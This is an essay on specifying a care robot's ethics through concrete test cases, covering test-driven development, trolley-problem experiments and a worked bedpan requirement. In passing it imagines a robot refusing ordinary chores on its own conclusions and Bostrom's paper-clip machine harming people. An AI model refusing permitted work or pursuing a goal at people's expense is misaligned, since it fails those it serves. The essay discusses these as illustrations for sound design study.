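# Specifying the ethics of a care robot through concrete test cases

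## Moral requirements for robots, and what a test case is

Machine ethics is the field that tries to make a machine's own conduct morally acceptable. Care robots, which do physical or supervisory tasks for patients or other dependent people, are a recurring example. One way to design such a robot is to work through concrete situations one at a time. The designers describe a situation, agree on what the robot should do in it, and write a general rule that produces that conduct. Then they try a harder situation and check whether the rule still produces the right conduct.

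In one easy case, a patient who cannot leave her bed needs to relieve herself and asks the robot in the room for a bedpan. A clean one is on a shelf, the robot can reach it and carry it, and nobody else needs the robot just then. The robot must bring her the bedpan because she has asked for help with a need she cannot meet by herself, and the robot can give that help.

The case is slightly altered from one by Sean Welsh, a philosopher who wrote his doctoral thesis on programming moral decisions. Bartneck (2020) interviewed him in *The Good Robot*, for a podcast on human-robot interaction. Welsh asked whether a robot should empty the bedpan of a sick man who cannot get to the toilet. He answered that of course it should, and then asked why. The version here adds a request from the patient, which may itself be part of the reason.

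Fetching a bedpan is a moral matter, though it is fair to doubt this because it looks like a chore. Welsh answers this sort of doubt by imagining a robot that refuses to do the dishes because it has read something online and concluded that people should wash up for themselves. The bedpan makes the point more strongly, because if the robot could have helped and stayed on its charger, somebody has wronged the patient, even if that somebody is the manufacturer. Welsh thinks robots have to learn the morally obvious before the morally contentious, and he adds that obvious conduct is also easier to sell. The order makes sense whatever one thinks of the sales argument, because a method that fails on the bedpan should not be trusted on a harder question.

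### The robot's conduct and its makers' conduct

Robot ethics and machine ethics are easily confused. In *Machine Ethics*, Winfield, Michael and colleagues use "robot ethics" or "AI ethics" for the larger field, which deals with how developers, manufacturers and operators should behave so that their machines do as little harm as possible. Machine ethics, the smaller field, studies how robots can themselves behave ethically. Winfield (2025) summarizes the distinction in *How to make an ethical robot, and why we probably shouldn't*: "Robot ethics are ethics for humans. Machine ethics are ethics for robots."

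The bedpan raises questions for both robot ethics and machine ethics. Robot ethics covers whether a hospital should give this task to a machine at all, whether the manufacturer tested the gripper properly, and who pays when it spills. *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots* also belongs to robot ethics, since it gives designers a step-by-step way to bring ethics into the design of a healthcare robot. What the robot does once the patient has asked is a question for machine ethics, and it remains even if the answers in robot ethics are discouraging. Misselhorn (2019), in *A Softwaremodule for an Ethical Elder Care Robot*, grants for the sake of argument that replacing human caregivers with machines is undesirable, but argues that care systems will still meet many situations in which they have to regulate their own behaviour morally.

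The fields overlap because people choose how a robot behaves. Welsh told Bartneck that he would attribute no responsibility to a robot running his code. He compared it to a puppet on a string and said that the responsibility lay with him or the company that hired him, even if the robot had learned its behaviour from training data. Machine ethics can accept this, because a requirement that a robot bring the bedpan specifies which conduct is acceptable and leaves open whether the robot can be blamed.

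Winfield and colleagues counted only five experimental demonstrations of ethical robots, all with very limited ethics and conducted in constrained laboratory settings. In July 2025 Winfield wrote that no real-world ethical robots existed and that none seemed likely for some years.

### Implicit and explicit ethical agents

A robot can do the right thing because its designers worked out beforehand what it should do, or because it acts on moral principles of its own. The philosopher James Moor drew this distinction in 2006 as part of a four-step scale. The lowest step covers ethical impact agents, whose actions have ethical consequences of any kind; Winfield's examples are kitchen knives and hammers. The highest covers full ethical agents, and humans are the only known examples.

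The two middle kinds, implicit and explicit ethical agents, matter for a care robot. An implicit ethical agent is designed to avoid bad outcomes, but has no ethics written into its software. *Implementations in Machine Ethics* (Tolmeijer, Kneer and colleagues, 2020) gives the example of an aircraft's autopilot, which should get passengers to their destination safely and on time. An explicit ethical agent adapts general principles or rules of ethical conduct to the situation it is in. In Philosophy Now's *Four Kinds of Ethical Robots*, Moor describes such agents as "acting from ethics, not merely according to ethics".

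Yale Scientific describes a robot caregiver whose designers foresee that an elderly patient may refuse her medicine and program the desired response directly, which they can do because the robot has so little freedom of action. On Moor's scale that robot is an implicit agent, because its designers did all the moral thinking. GenEth, a system built by Michael Anderson and Susan Leigh Anderson, comes closer to an explicit agent. It acquired ethical rules through training, and one of the questions it handles is whether a health worker or robot should accept a patient's decision about treatment as final or try to change her mind. The Andersons put its decisions in several areas to a small panel of five ethicists, whose agreement ranged from 75% to 100%, and the treatment question was the most contested. Winfield and colleagues, who report this result, call all five of the demonstrations they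 reviewed certainly implicit and only "arguably" explicit.

Winfield and colleagues reject the criticism, sometimes made of such machines, that they are only a little safer than usual and not ethical. They give the example of a passer-by who stops a distracted child from walking into a hole in the pavement. They argue that the act keeps the child safe and is also moral, because it expresses care for her. They concede that robots have no intentions, but say that designers do, and that an ethical robot embodies its designers' good intentions. This is a decent answer to the question of whether the bedpan robot's conduct has moral worth. It gives less support to the claim that the robot is a moral agent, since it attributes the care to the designers.

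Tolmeijer and colleagues object that Moor draws his distinction without defining a moral agent, so one can dispute whether an autopilot is an agent at all. A more practical difficulty is that an observer who checks only what a robot does cannot tell which of the two kinds it is. One robot may have a fixed response to the word "bedpan", while another works out from a principle about patients' needs that it ought to fetch one, and both bring the bedpan.

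The difference does show when a robot has to explain itself or handle an unforeseen situation. A robot that acts on stated principles can cite them when asked to justify its actions, which Scientific American describes as essential if people are to be comfortable around robots. Robohub's *Teaching robots to behave ethically* adds that prior programming alone is not enough for taking care of people, because human behaviour is too complex and variable.

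### Requirement, specification, test case, expected verdict

These terms come from software engineering and are easier to grasp through an example with no moral stakes. Suppose a car park charges nothing for the first hour and three dollars for each further hour or part of an hour. That tariff is a *requirement* on the payment program, a general statement of what the program must do under stated conditions. Other requirements will cover lost tickets and cars left overnight. The *specification* is the whole set of requirements that programmers build the program to meet and check it against.

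A *test case* is much smaller. It pairs one situation with what the program must do in it. For example, if a car enters at 9:00 and leaves at 11:30, the program must charge six dollars. Someone works out the six dollars from the tariff before running the program. If they ran it first and then judged whether its answer looked about right, the test would catch very few errors.

A single test case also rules out few wrong programs. A program that charges every driver six dollars passes this one, but it fails another case in which a driver leaves after forty minutes and must pay nothing. Writing test cases is also useful for finding gaps in the requirement. For example, the tariff doesn't specify whether a driver who leaves after 55 minutes and drives straight back in gets another free hour. The owner has to decide that before anyone can write the test.

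All of this carries over to a care robot. A requirement is a general statement of what the robot must do under stated conditions, and the specification is the whole set of requirements that engineers build the robot to and check it against. A test case describes a situation and gives the conduct the robot must show in it. The answer that counts as right is the *expected verdict*, and people fix it before they try the robot. In the bedpan case the situation consists of the patient, her request, the bedpan within reach and the idle robot, and the expected verdict is that the robot brings the bedpan. A first requirement might be no more than this: *if a patient who cannot leave bed asks for a bedpan, and the robot can bring one, the robot must bring it.*

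The only facts in a test case are those in its description. Welsh told Bartneck that he works with what he calls "all things represented", meaning that the program receives a report containing everything that bears on the decision. He does not claim that it would cope in the open world, where new things might happen. So passing the bedpan case shows that a robot gives the right answer once it has the facts. It does not show that the robot can tell, in a dark ward, that a mumbling patient wants a bedpan and not a blanket, which is a separate and hard engineering problem.

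The car park also differs in that its owner can set the tariff as he likes, whereas nobody can choose what the right action is at a patient's bedside.

In *Exploratory moral code*, Welsh (2019) applied the method to ethics. Engineers call it test-driven development, and they write each test before the code that must pass it. Welsh defined a set of moral test cases and then developed code that could pass them. By the time he spoke to Bartneck, the code worked on about seventy cases, which he called the beginning of a long voyage.

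### Duty, consequence and prima facie duty

A verdict such as "bring the bedpan" can rest on different kinds of reason. One kind is a duty, something it would be wrong, and not just unhelpful, for the agent not to do. Deontological theories put duty first and judge an action in itself, not by its results. *Towards the Ethical Robot* (Gips 1991), an early paper by a computer scientist, uses as its example the ten moral rules of the philosopher Bernard Gert, which include "Don't kill", "Keep your promise" and "Do your duty". Bringing the bedpan fits most naturally under the last of these, because a robot with a carer's job has to do what carers owe their patients.

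Another kind of reason looks to consequences: what happens to people if the robot acts or fails to act. Consequentialist theories judge actions by nothing else. Gips writes the general form of their scoring as a sum over everyone affected,

∑ wᵢ pᵢ

where pᵢ is the amount of happiness or other good that person *i* ends up with and wᵢ is the weight that person gets. The right action is the one with the highest total. Utilitarians give everybody the same weight, while an egoist gives himself a weight of one and everybody else zero. Some theorists would give extra weight to people who are badly off. In the bare bedpan case these choices hardly matter. Bringing the bedpan makes the patient much better off and changes nothing for anyone else, so every scheme that gives her a weight above zero favours bringing it. Harder cases lose that convenience, and Gips points to a "tremendous problem of measurement"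 in predicting people's well-being in a form that anyone could add up or even compare. A theory can also care about consequences without caring only about them. A moral philosopher whom Winfield and colleagues quote guesses that most of his profession would say that any plausible theory has to do at least that much.

Duties can conflict. In Gips's example, a robot makes a promise and then realises that keeping it might cause someone pain. The usual way of handling such conflicts comes from the British philosopher W. D. Ross, who in 1930 introduced the idea of a *prima facie duty*, a duty that holds unless a weightier one overrides it. The Latin means "at first sight", which is slightly misleading, because Ross meant a real duty, even when another overrides it. Bringing the bedpan is a prima facie duty, and in the bare case it settles what the robot must do because no other duty competes with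 it. Ross's idea doesn't include a method for deciding which of two duties weighs more, so anyone who wants to program it has to supply one. Welsh modelled the "reactive duties" in his own code on Ross's duties.

### From theory downward and from cases upward

Designers can specify a robot's ethics top-down, by choosing a moral theory and deriving from it what the robot must do, or bottom-up, by starting from particular situations and perhaps reaching general rules later. Allen, Smit and Wallach (2005) distinguished these two approaches and a hybrid of them in *Artificial morality*.

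Tolmeijer and colleagues call an approach top-down if it is driven by theory and bottom-up if the machine learns. Winfield and colleagues reverse the terms, using "top-down" for training a machine and "bottom-up" for constraining it with rules written in advance. Specifying a robot from test cases is bottom-up in a looser sense than either, because people draw the general rule from the cases and write it down, and the robot need not learn anything.

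In the bedpan case, designers working top-down adopt a theory, say Gips's sum with equal weights, and give the robot estimates of how the patient will fare with and without the bedpan. The robot then calculates that it should fetch the bedpan. Designers working bottom-up already have the instruction to fetch it and look for a rule that yields it. The two procedures agree here, but they would differ if the robot calculated that it should leave the patient waiting. A designer working from theory would have to find a mistake in the estimates or accept the result, while a designer working from cases would treat it as a failed test and have to change the rule.

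*A qualified defense of top-down approaches in machine ethics* recommends theory-driven design for contexts where the ethical questions have fairly uncontroversial answers, and the bedpan case seems to be one of those. Gips was less sure that ethical theories were ready for this use. He observed that even an ethical system with whole books devoted to it often lacks the detail a programmer needs. He wondered whether an engineer should instead follow Mother Teresa around, ask her why she does what she does, and try to put her reasoning into a program. Welsh complained to Bartneck about people who try to solve ethics with "one line of code", and his example was Jeremy Bentham's principle that happiness decides everything.

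In practice the two can mix. Welsh's thesis starts from test cases, but the code that passes them contains explicit duties, along with ideas borrowed from Kant and the political philosopher John Rawls. He ends with a general moral theory and claims that the code gives it "tentative support".

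## Turning a case into a requirement

Designers who start from cases can fool themselves by picking cases that suit a rule they already have in mind. Programmers face the same temptation when they test their own code, and test-driven development is one remedy. Kent Beck, an American programmer who says he rediscovered the technique, demonstrated it to a colleague in 1995 and described it in a book in 2003.

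### Beck's cycle

So many people have since criticised something else under the same name that Beck, in *Canon TDD*, restated the technique in five steps:

1. List the situations that the new behaviour has to cover.
2. Turn exactly one of them into a test that a computer can run.
3. Change the code until that test and all earlier tests pass.
4. Tidy the code if it needs it, without changing what it does.
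5. Take the next item from the list, and go on until the list is empty.

Programmers shorten this to "red, green, refactor". Red is a failing test, green is a passing one, and refactoring is the tidying.

In the car-park tariff, the first hour is free and each further hour or part of one costs three dollars. The programmer lists three stays to cover: forty minutes, two and a half hours, and four hours. She first writes a test that a forty-minute stay costs nothing. It fails because there is no program yet, so she writes the simplest program that passes, which charges everybody nothing. The tariff is still wrong, but the test passes, so she writes the next one, that a stay of two and a half hours costs six dollars. This test fails, and she adds a line that charges six dollars for anything over an hour.

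The next test is a four-hour stay, which must cost nine dollars. Adding a third special case would be silly, so she has the program multiply the time after the first hour by three. The new test passes, but the test for two and a half hours, which had passed, now fails because the program charges $4.50 for the hour and a half after the first hour. She forgot to round up part-hours, and she found out only because she ran the earlier tests again.

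Watching a test fail before writing the code helps show that the test checks something. *A red-green-refactor checklist* (ploeh blog, 2019) lists four questions about this step, including whether the test failed because of an assertion, the line that states what must be true. A test that passes before anyone has written the code may be checking nothing, and one that fails because of a typing error hasn't checked anything yet.

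Writing only enough code to pass a test keeps untested code out. Shore, in *AoAD2 Practice*, cites the saying that nobody should write production code without a failing test, so every line exists because a test called for it. He also recommends very small steps, with a result within a minute or two. He says the technique does not prevent mistakes but reveals them while they are still easy to fix.

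Beck describes several mistakes, two of which matter for ethics. Some programmers run the code and copy its answer into the test as the expected value, which removes the double check that makes the test valuable. Others turn the whole list into tests before making any of them pass, then have to rewrite the remaining tests because of what they learn from the first.

He also says that the order of the tests can significantly affect the final result, and he leaves open how much the code depends on its starting point. One of his readers pointed to a worked example in which one order of tests led a programmer to bubble sort and another led to quicksort, a different method that also sorts correctly. Someone who writes moral rules this way should expect the order of the cases to affect the rules too, but two rules that agree on every test so far may not be equally good.

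### The Oracle and the runaway tram

In *Ethical Test Driven Development* (2020), Highstead, West and two colleagues at Carleton University in Ottawa adapted Beck's cycle to machine ethics. They think the waterfall method, software engineers' name for a process in which work flows one way, is a bad way to build a moral agent. Under this method, philosophers would work out how an ideal observer would judge, meaning someone who knows every non-moral fact and reasons consistently, and engineers would then build a machine to match. This assumes that the philosophers' principles will cover every real situation. Even if they did, they would not tell an engineer how to put them into a machine that has to perceive things and act on them.

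In their alternative, philosophers turn judgements into specific moral tests and put these into a store called the Oracle. The programmers see only the tests, and must work out what each one means for their particular agent and its surroundings, write code until the agent passes, and check that it still passes every earlier test.

Programmers also need to ask the philosophers for clarification when a test is too vague to run. Philosophers need to see the results, because an agent can pass every test and still do something terrible that no test covered. Highstead and colleagues illustrate this with the philosopher Nick Bostrom's hypothetical machine that makes paper clips out of whatever is available, including people. They recommend running the tests in realistic simulations or real surroundings, where unplanned behavior can appear.

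Highstead and colleagues used the trolley problem, a standard puzzle in moral philosophy, for their demonstration. A tram that has lost its brakes will kill five people on the track unless someone at a lever diverts it to a spur line, where it will kill one. They modelled this in ACT-R, a software framework for simulating human thinking. One agent is the tram, which runs toward location two unless the switch sends it to location three. The other agent controls the switch and has to make the moral judgement.

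At first the controlling agent contains no code, so the tram runs to location two, kills the one person there, and the test fails. The programmers then add one instruction, which is to always operate the switch. That saves the person at location two, but in the next test the person is at location three and the tram kills her. So they make the agent check where the person is first. If she is at location two, it sends the tram to three, and if she is at location three, it sends the tram to two. The agent now passes both tests.

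In the full trolley problem, there are five people at location two and one at location three, so the agent's instructions conflict because each line has somebody on it. The programmers replace these instructions with a rule to operate the switch if there are fewer people on the other line. The tram then kills one person instead of five, and the test passes. Highstead and colleagues report that this last version covers all five of their test scenarios.

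The programmers describe the change as a moral one. They call the agent that looked for a person on each line "essentially deontological", and the agent that counts is utilitarian in every test. The label "deontological" seems generous. An instruction to steer away from an occupied track has the form of a duty, but the programmers added it to prevent a death, and it could equally be a first attempt at counting. Nobody told them to write a utilitarian agent. They wrote the shortest code that would pass these tests, and that code counts lives.

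Highstead and colleagues expect the method to run into trouble with the footbridge version of the problem, which has no lever. You stand on a bridge beside a man large enough to stop the tram, and you can save the five only by pushing him onto the track. As in the lever version, one person dies instead of five, so an agent that minimises deaths will push him, and most people find that repugnant. Highstead and colleagues explain the difference between the two versions by the doctrine of double effect, which they trace to the medieval theologian Thomas Aquinas. The doctrine holds that it is wrong to kill someone intentionally, but that it can be acceptable to save five people while foreseeing, and not intending, that one will die.

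Highstead and colleagues did not run the footbridge test. They say that adding it "would break this model", and the model's design supports that claim. The agent has information about how many people are on each line and which way the switch is set, but not about whether a death is the means of rescue or a side effect of it. Adjusting the arithmetic therefore can't produce one answer at the lever and another on the bridge. The programmers would have to add something new to the agent's representation of the situation. Highstead and colleagues conclude that the footbridge case requires new tests and different sets of ethical values, and then a model of how people choose between those sets.

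One can read this as a defect in the method or as a sign that it works. On the second reading, the footbridge would be a failing test like any other, and it would show that counting lives was a poor summary of what the philosophers believed. But in the car park the programmer could fix a failing test with one line of code. Here the programmer would have to give up the agent's main idea, and the cycle offers no help in finding a better one.

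Hiding the philosophers' reasons from the programmers probably makes this worse. It stops programmers from writing a favourite theory into the code and calling it tested, but it also leaves them to guess what a test is for, and someone who has seen only lever cases will guess that only the number of deaths matters. As Highstead and colleagues say, the process does not specify which principles an agent should have, so a bad set of tests would produce a bad agent. Their safeguard is to open the Oracles to inspection, and they hope people will one day be able to trace any action back through the agent to the test cases and the principles behind them.

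### Welsh's method and his first cases

Nallur (2020) surveyed the field in *Landscape of Machine Implemented Ethics* and found that many builders use dilemmas in place of validation, counting a machine as a success if it resolves the dilemma in a particular way. He also found no settled way to validate such machines objectively.

Sean Welsh chose different cases. His 2019 thesis combines two methods that he calls test-centric: psychometric AI and Beck's test-driven development. Psychometric AI, which Selmer Bringsjord and Bettina Schimanski proposed in 2003, aims to build machines that score well on the kind of tests psychologists give to people. Its tests evaluate the machine and may come after it is finished, whereas the tests in Beck's cycle determine what the programmer writes next. Welsh uses the same set of moral cases for both purposes.

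Before his doctorate, Welsh spent seventeen years in software engineering for employers that included British Telecom and the credit-rating firm Fitch, according to his profile at The Conversation. He used a term from that field when he told Bartneck that people need to agree on a "requirements spec for a moral robot" before anyone designs one. He also hoped the work would clarify the human debate, since a programmer has to find out exactly what "fairness" or "need" means before trying to automate it.

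Welsh first asks what information would solve one particular case and no other. For the lever case, he needs little more than a value for a human life and a value for throwing the switch. He then asks what is different about a related case, such as one where a surgeon could kill a healthy person and use the organs to save five patients. Most people who would pull the lever would not operate, and Welsh thinks the difference is risk. When everyone involved has freely accepted a risk, it can be right to minimise the damage. But the person the surgeon would kill had not accepted one, and neither had the man on the footbridge. Welsh's code therefore also needs a true-or-false value for whether the person assumed the risk.

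This gives a programmer something to do when the footbridge test fails, which Highstead and colleagues do not quite provide. They expect to need another set of values, while Welsh adds one fact to the description and lets the decision depend on it. But his solution works only if that fact distinguishes the two cases. In the version of the trolley problem that Highstead and colleagues use, nothing indicates that the people on the line accepted any risk by being there. If they were out for a walk, Welsh's distinction disappears, but many people would still pull the lever and refuse to push. Welsh admits that concepts like innocence are hard to define for a machine. He describes the undertaking as a project of forty or fifty years and compares it to the long search for a way to find longitude at sea.

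That is a reason to begin with duties that nobody disputes. Welsh finds them by going through an ordinary day and asking what would have happened if he had done the opposite of each thing he did. He had promised Bartneck he would arrive at half past two, and he did. He parked in a parking space, not in the middle of the road. Doing the opposite would have been wrong in each case, but it had never crossed his mind, so he had never thought of these as moral decisions.

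He supports the point with his experience as a political staffer in Australia. Reporters crowd into question time, when the parties fight, but about four bills in five pass without an argument. That figure comes from memory and concerns legislation, so it is weak evidence of how much people agree in ethics. Still, it is fair to say that people notice moral questions mostly when they argue about them.

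Undisputed duties are common, and they also make better tests. If the robot fails a test whose expected verdict is disputed, the requirement may be badly written or the verdict may be wrong, and the designers can't tell which explanation to act on. When everyone agrees that the patient should get her bedpan, a failure can only be due to the requirement.

A robot that passes seventy easy cases may still be unable to handle the first hard one. Welsh answers that the robot should often stay out of hard cases. If a pregnant girl of fifteen asks the household robot whether she should have an abortion, he would have it say that it is sorry it cannot help and tell her to talk to her mother. Not everyone will like the advice to talk to her mother, but designers can also write a test for whether the robot declines politely.

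### The bedpan in six tests

Welsh mentioned the bedpan in an interview that appeared on 17 March 2020. He counted it among the cases he worked on alongside the classic problems of philosophy, so it may well be in his thesis too, although the abstract does not mention it. His robot had to empty the pan, which is one of six tests here.

Designers cannot run a written requirement like a program, so they test it by imagining a robot that does only what the words require, in the easiest way possible. If that robot would give the expected verdict, the requirement passes. If it would obey every word and still act wrongly, the requirement fails. The designers then add the fewest words that fix it and recheck the earlier cases with the new wording.

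In all six tests the patient cannot leave her bed, there is a clean bedpan on the shelf, and nobody else needs the robot.

| Situation | Expected verdict | Words added to the requirement |
|---|---|---|
| She asks aloud for a bedpan. The robot is free. | The robot brings it. | "If a patient who cannot leave bed asks for a bedpan, and the robot can bring one, the robot must bring it" |
| She asks. A table by the door is closer to the shelf than her bed is. | The robot puts the pan where she can take hold of it. | "to within her reach" |
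| She asks. The robot could set off now or in an hour. | The pan arrives while it is still of use to her. | "in time for her to use it" |
| She has used the pan, and it is still in the bed. | The robot takes it away and empties it. | "and when she has finished must take it away and empty it" |
| She tells a visitor about a nurse who once dropped a bedpan. | The robot stays where it is. | None |
| She has a breathing tube and cannot speak. She points at the pan and then at herself. | The robot brings it, just as if she had spoken. | "by speech or by any other sign" |

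After the sixth test, the requirement reads: *If a patient who cannot leave bed asks for a bedpan, by speech or by any other sign, and the robot can bring one, the robot must bring it to within her reach, in time for her to use it, and when she has finished must take it away and empty it.* It has grown from 22 words to 52, although nobody disputed any of the verdicts.

The test in which the robot leaves the pan by the door is partly about what "bring" means. Most people would say the robot had not brought the patient the pan. But a programmer could reasonably take "bring" to mean "carry into the room", and then the usual meaning of the word would not help the patient. Writing the case down settles which meaning the designers intended.

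To define lateness, the designers could have written "within five minutes", which an engineer can check with a clock. But nobody derived the five minutes from anything, and some patients can't wait that long. The designers actually mean "in time for her to use it", which the robot has no instrument to measure. A working specification would probably need both, with the number as an engineer's estimate of how soon that is on a particular ward. If patients turn out to need the bedpan sooner, the designers would have to change the number.

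The patient asked for a bedpan but never said what should happen to it after she used it. A robot that only carries out instructions would leave the used pan in the bed until she asked again. The verdict is that she should not have to ask, so the requirement seems to be more than a rule for obeying orders.

The test in which the patient tells a visitor a story passes straight away, because she has not asked for anything. In test-driven development that is a reason for suspicion, since a test that has never failed may be unable to fail. The designers can check by running it against a worse requirement, under which the robot must fetch a pan whenever a patient says "pan". The robot then crosses the room in the middle of her story and fails the test. This shows that the test can fail, so they keep it.

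Repeating the earlier tests proves useful in the next case. For the patient with the breathing tube, the designers might first replace "asks for a bedpan" with "draws attention to a bedpan", so that pointing counts and the new test passes. But the earlier case of the patient telling a visitor a story now fails, because she drew attention to a bedpan without asking for one. The designers made the same kind of mistake as the programmer who forgot to round up. They could instead write "asks for a bedpan, by speech or by any other sign", which still requires a request but allows any way of making it.

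The designers could have written "whenever she needs a bedpan", which would also cover a patient too confused or too ill to give any sign. But that wording would have the robot judge for itself what a silent patient needs, and the designers would be basing it on a single test about a woman who pointed. They therefore list the silent patient as a separate test, along with a patient who can reach the pan but can't raise herself onto it.

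The remaining step is to tidy the wording, and "to within her reach, in time for her to use it" could shrink to "so that she can use it". She can't use a pan left by the door or one that arrives an hour late, so the shorter wording passes both tests. It also seems to cover the patient who can't raise herself, a case the designers have not reached yet. But Beck warns against generalising too soon, writing that "Duplication is a hint, not a command." The longer wording gives an engineer a distance and a time to work with, while the shorter one leaves the robot to judge what counts as being able to use a pan. After six tests, it is reasonable to keep the longer wording for now.

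People did all the generalising here, but software such as GenEth can do some of it. An early medical system by Michael Anderson and colleagues, which Nallur describes, also derived its rules from training cases, but it only advised nurses, and nobody tested it with real users. Writing a requirement by hand takes longer, but the designers know which case each phrase came from.

### Starting from values

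The six tests cover where the pan is, when it gets there and what happens to it afterwards. A nurse might notice that they leave out things she would do, such as drawing the curtain first, saying a few words and perhaps seeing pain in the patient's face.

In *Designing robots with care* (2012), the philosopher of technology Aimee van Wynsberghe asked how designers can make care robots support the fundamental values in care. Her answer, care-centred value-sensitive design, adapts value-sensitive design, a more general approach that aims to build society's values into technology systematically. *Emotional Labor and the Problem of Exploitation in Roboticized Care Practices* describes her approach as arguably the most developed attempt to apply the ethics of care to assistive robots.

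Van Wynsberghe takes her values from the political theorist Joan Tronto, who divided care into four connected stages, each with a moral element. Noticing that someone needs care calls for attentiveness, taking it on calls for responsibility, and giving the care calls for competence. Receiving care involves reciprocity, which some versions call responsiveness, because the patient's reaction is part of whether the care was good. Van Wynsberghe's lecture slides, *Understanding the complexity of care in context*, give three steps for applying these elements. Designers first describe the present practice in its setting and how the four elements appear in it. Next, they describe the robot and its capabilities. Finally, they describe the practice again with the robot in it and compare the two descriptions of the practice.

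Van Wynsberghe's example in the slides is lifting a patient in a nursing home. Nurses there use a mechanical lift with a remote control, and she points out that this already limits contact, because the nurse watches the remote and the patient hangs too high for eye contact. She compares two robots. RI-MAN, from a Japanese research institute, lifts the patient by itself, so the machine takes over every element of the care. HAL, an exoskeleton, takes the weight while the nurse does the lifting, so the nurse and patient can still attend to each other. Van Wynsberghe judges HAL ethically sound for hospitals and nursing homes. She argues that patients need to trust their carers to be honest about symptoms and take their medicine, and that lifting is one of the times when this trust forms. She suggests that RI-MAN may suit a private home better.

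The method's best-known product is the "wee-bot", a robot that van Wynsberghe proposed for collecting and testing urine samples from children with cancer. According to *Designing robots with care*, a University of Twente news item about her doctorate, she proposed it because nurses currently handle the urine of patients on chemotherapy, which is risky. In *A method for integrating ethics into the design of robots*, she presents the wee-bot as evidence that her approach can translate ethical values into technical design requirements, but it shows only that a philosopher can do so on paper. *From care practices to speculative vignettes* notes that her work is widely acclaimed but reports no known empirical study that follows the method.

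Van Wynsberghe's approach therefore also produces requirements case by case. She told the university that nobody can call a robot suited to care in general and that "You need to reassess each case individually." Her approach differs from the table mainly in what would show a requirement to be wrong. Designers who start from attentiveness can always say that their robot is attentive. They can't defend a robot this way in the case of the patient with the breathing tube, because it is clear whether she gets the bedpan. But the table contains only what its designers thought to include, and they thought mostly about moving an object.

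The care values can fill that gap if designers use them at the start of Beck's cycle, when they list the test cases. Privacy suggests a case where the robot arrives during visiting hours and the curtain is open. Reciprocity suggests one where the robot puts the pan within reach of the patient's weak arm and she shakes her head. Responsibility suggests one where the pan spills and no nurse knows. The expected verdicts are not hard to supply: the robot should close the curtain, move the pan to her other side, and tell a nurse.

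Some parts of care may be hard to turn into requirements. In *When Should We Use Care Robots?*, Santoni de Sio and van Wynsberghe (2015) distinguish goal-directed activities, such as surgery, which are done for a result, from practice-oriented activities, such as spending an evening with friends, which are done largely for their own sake. Most activities are partly both, and which side one sees depends on how the activity is described. Lifting a patient is a matter of angle, speed and force if the goal is to get her into the wheelchair, but it is also a time when she is vulnerable and learns whether she can trust the person holding her. They conclude that it is permissible to give a robot at least the goal-directed part, provided that it does not take over a role that belongs to the practice-oriented part.

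On that view, the bedpan task divides fairly well into two parts. Fetching the pan, carrying it and emptying it are goal-directed, and all the words the six tests added concern those tasks. Helping a patient onto the pan is much more like lifting her. For the patient who can't raise herself, the designers may decide that the robot should fetch a nurse along with the bedpan. They can write that decision into a test case, but a test case can't turn the robot's own help into the kind of attention that van Wynsberghe thinks the nurse would give.

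Setting matters as well. *From Moral Will to Moral Skill*, a thesis at Delft University of Technology, describes a project in which engineers turned ethical demands into constraints on a robot's design. It then compared the reactions of twenty people, including care receivers, caregivers and managers, and found that the same robot behaviour drew different value judgements in different care settings. The sample is small, but the finding fits van Wynsberghe's separate verdicts on RI-MAN for the nursing home and the private home, so the "situation" column has to include the place. The six bedpan tests assume a ward with nurses within call, and designers of a robot for someone living alone would have to go through all six again.

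## Why an obvious duty needs a reason stated as consequences

The 52-word requirement describes what the robot must do but gives no reason for doing it. Nurses seem to manage without one. A nurse who hears the request fetches the pan, and she would think it odd if somebody asked her why. There is still a good argument for writing the reason into the robot's specification:

1. A nurse can skip the reason because she already knows what follows if she does nothing. The patient will be in growing discomfort and will then soil the bed. She will be ashamed, and if she lies there for long her skin may break down.
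2. The nurse uses this knowledge to work out how fast to go, what would do in place of a pan, when to offer one unasked, and what she can put down in order to fetch it.
3. A robot has no discomfort or disgust of its own from which to learn any of this.
4. A robot with only the 52 words can therefore handle the cases that the words cover, but it has nothing to go on when one of the nurse's other questions comes up.
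5. Designers could write a separate rule for each question. They would have to work out each rule from the consequences, though, and they would miss the situations they didn't think of.
6. So they should put the consequences themselves into the specification, and state that these are bad for the patient.

Step 3 comes from Welsh, who told Bartneck that people are good at telling good from bad because their bodies have pleasure and pain circuits, which robots lack. Disgust, anger and a sense of one's own interests also influence what people find reasonable. He thinks there are dozens of such basic concepts, and that designers will have to represent all of them because any one might matter in a particular case.

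Steps 1 and 2 describe a good nurse. Robert Francis's public inquiry into Stafford Hospital in England, which reported in 2013, found that staff had left patients in soiled bedclothes for long periods and had not helped them to the toilet despite repeated requests. Those staff could feel disgust like anyone else, so the knowledge in step 1 doesn't guarantee good care. The argument depends only on the weaker claim that good care draws on that knowledge.

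Step 3 is also a little dated. A robot that runs on a language model can probably produce a decent list of what happens to a patient who gets no bedpan, because people have written a great deal about nursing. But engineers can check a robot only against something they have written down, so the list still belongs in the specification.

### Four questions the 52 words leave open

Suppose two patients ask for a bedpan, one because she took a laxative an hour ago and the other as a precaution before lunch. The robot must bring both pans "in time for her to use it", but the first patient may have two minutes and the second half an hour. If the robot's instructions include the purpose, which is to keep the patient from soiling herself, the laxative becomes a reason to hurry.

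Now suppose the physiotherapist said this morning that the patient may walk a few steps with help, but the patient asks for a bedpan out of habit. She can leave her bed, so the requirement no longer applies and the robot may stay on its charger. A nurse would help her walk to the toilet or bring a commode chair, since either would serve the same purpose as the bedpan.

The designers also set aside the patient who makes no request. If a confused patient plucks at her blanket and tries to climb over the bed rail, but has not asked for anything by speech or any other sign, the robot does nothing.

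Finally, the patient makes the request while the robot is carrying lunch trays, which must arrive by noon under another requirement. Both requirements use the word "must", so their wording gives no basis for ranking them. Any method of ranking duties has to start from how each delay affects people.

Designers could fix all four with more rules, such as one that counts a commode as a bedpan, and that might work quite well on a single ward with a short equipment list. They would still need to consider the consequences to know that a commode counts and a washing-up bowl does not. Whether the robot needs to consider them too depends on how much of its work the designers can foresee. Step 5 is therefore the weakest step for a robot that only fetches bedpans, and much stronger for one that does whatever comes up on a night shift.

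### Welsh's graphs and reactive duties

Welsh encodes the reasons in the robot. He holds that moral reasoning needs, at a minimum, representations of classification (what kind of thing something is), causation (what leads to what) and evaluation (what is good or bad). He draws causation as a *directed acyclic graph*, a set of points joined by arrows in which following the arrows never leads back to the starting point. He says classification and evaluation can take a similar form. A programmer can convert such graphs into logical and mathematical statements for a computer to process.

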